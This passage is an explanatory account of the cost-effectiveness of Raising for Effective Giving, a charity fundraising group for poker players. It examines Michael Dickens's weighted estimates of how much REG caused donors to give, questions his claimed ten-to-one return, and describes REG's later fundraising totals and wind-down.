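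REG's expenses were $52,318, so to pay for itself it needed to cause only 13% of the $407,000 in donations, or 20% of the $263,000 that went to other organizations. This calculation treats a dollar given to any charity on the list as equal to a dollar spent on REG. Dickens instead weighted each type of charity by how much good he thought it did. When he gave MIRI the highest weight, a dollar to a charity in his "other" category counted for a tenth as much as a dollar to MIRI. With those weights, he found that every $10 spent on REG over its first four quarters produced the equivalent of about $16 for MIRI. When he gave the highest weight to an organization that evaluates animal charities, the result was $15.

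These margins are thin, given that the calculation assumes REG caused every donation. If a bit more than a third of the weighted money would have come anyway, a gift to REG would have done no better than one made directly to Dickens's favorite charity. The 2014 figures are somewhat better for a donor who cared only about poverty. Up to $113,000 went to poverty charities, about twice REG's expenses, so REG would have had to cause roughly half of those donations to break even.

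Dickens also wrote that REG had raised $10 for every dollar it spent in 2014. His own figures give a little less than $8, or about $5 without the gifts to GBS Schweiz. Leaving out Jacobson instead gives $3. It's fair to count him, since REG's plan was to sign up many players and wait for one of them to win big, but a group that had existed for six months couldn't expect to have the world champion every year. The first half of 2015 is a better guide to an ordinary season, because REG counted another $210,000 without any comparable win. Its expenses for those months were probably around $50,000.

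Dickens decided to give REG his entire donation budget for 2015. He planned to reconsider if its ratio fell to five to one and it didn't raise more for charities working on the far future.

Nobody seems to have asked the first members what they would have done without REG. For a poker fundraising drive in December 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation did study large donors' giving histories and question some of the donors and their charities. It credited itself with about 60% of the $5.4 million raised.

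REG has raised more than $14 million from poker players, by Caviola's count. Its parent organization decided in 2019 to maintain REG without expanding it, and is now in liquidation. DLD's *Liv Boeree*, a speaker profile for a conference in September 2025, still describes REG as active.
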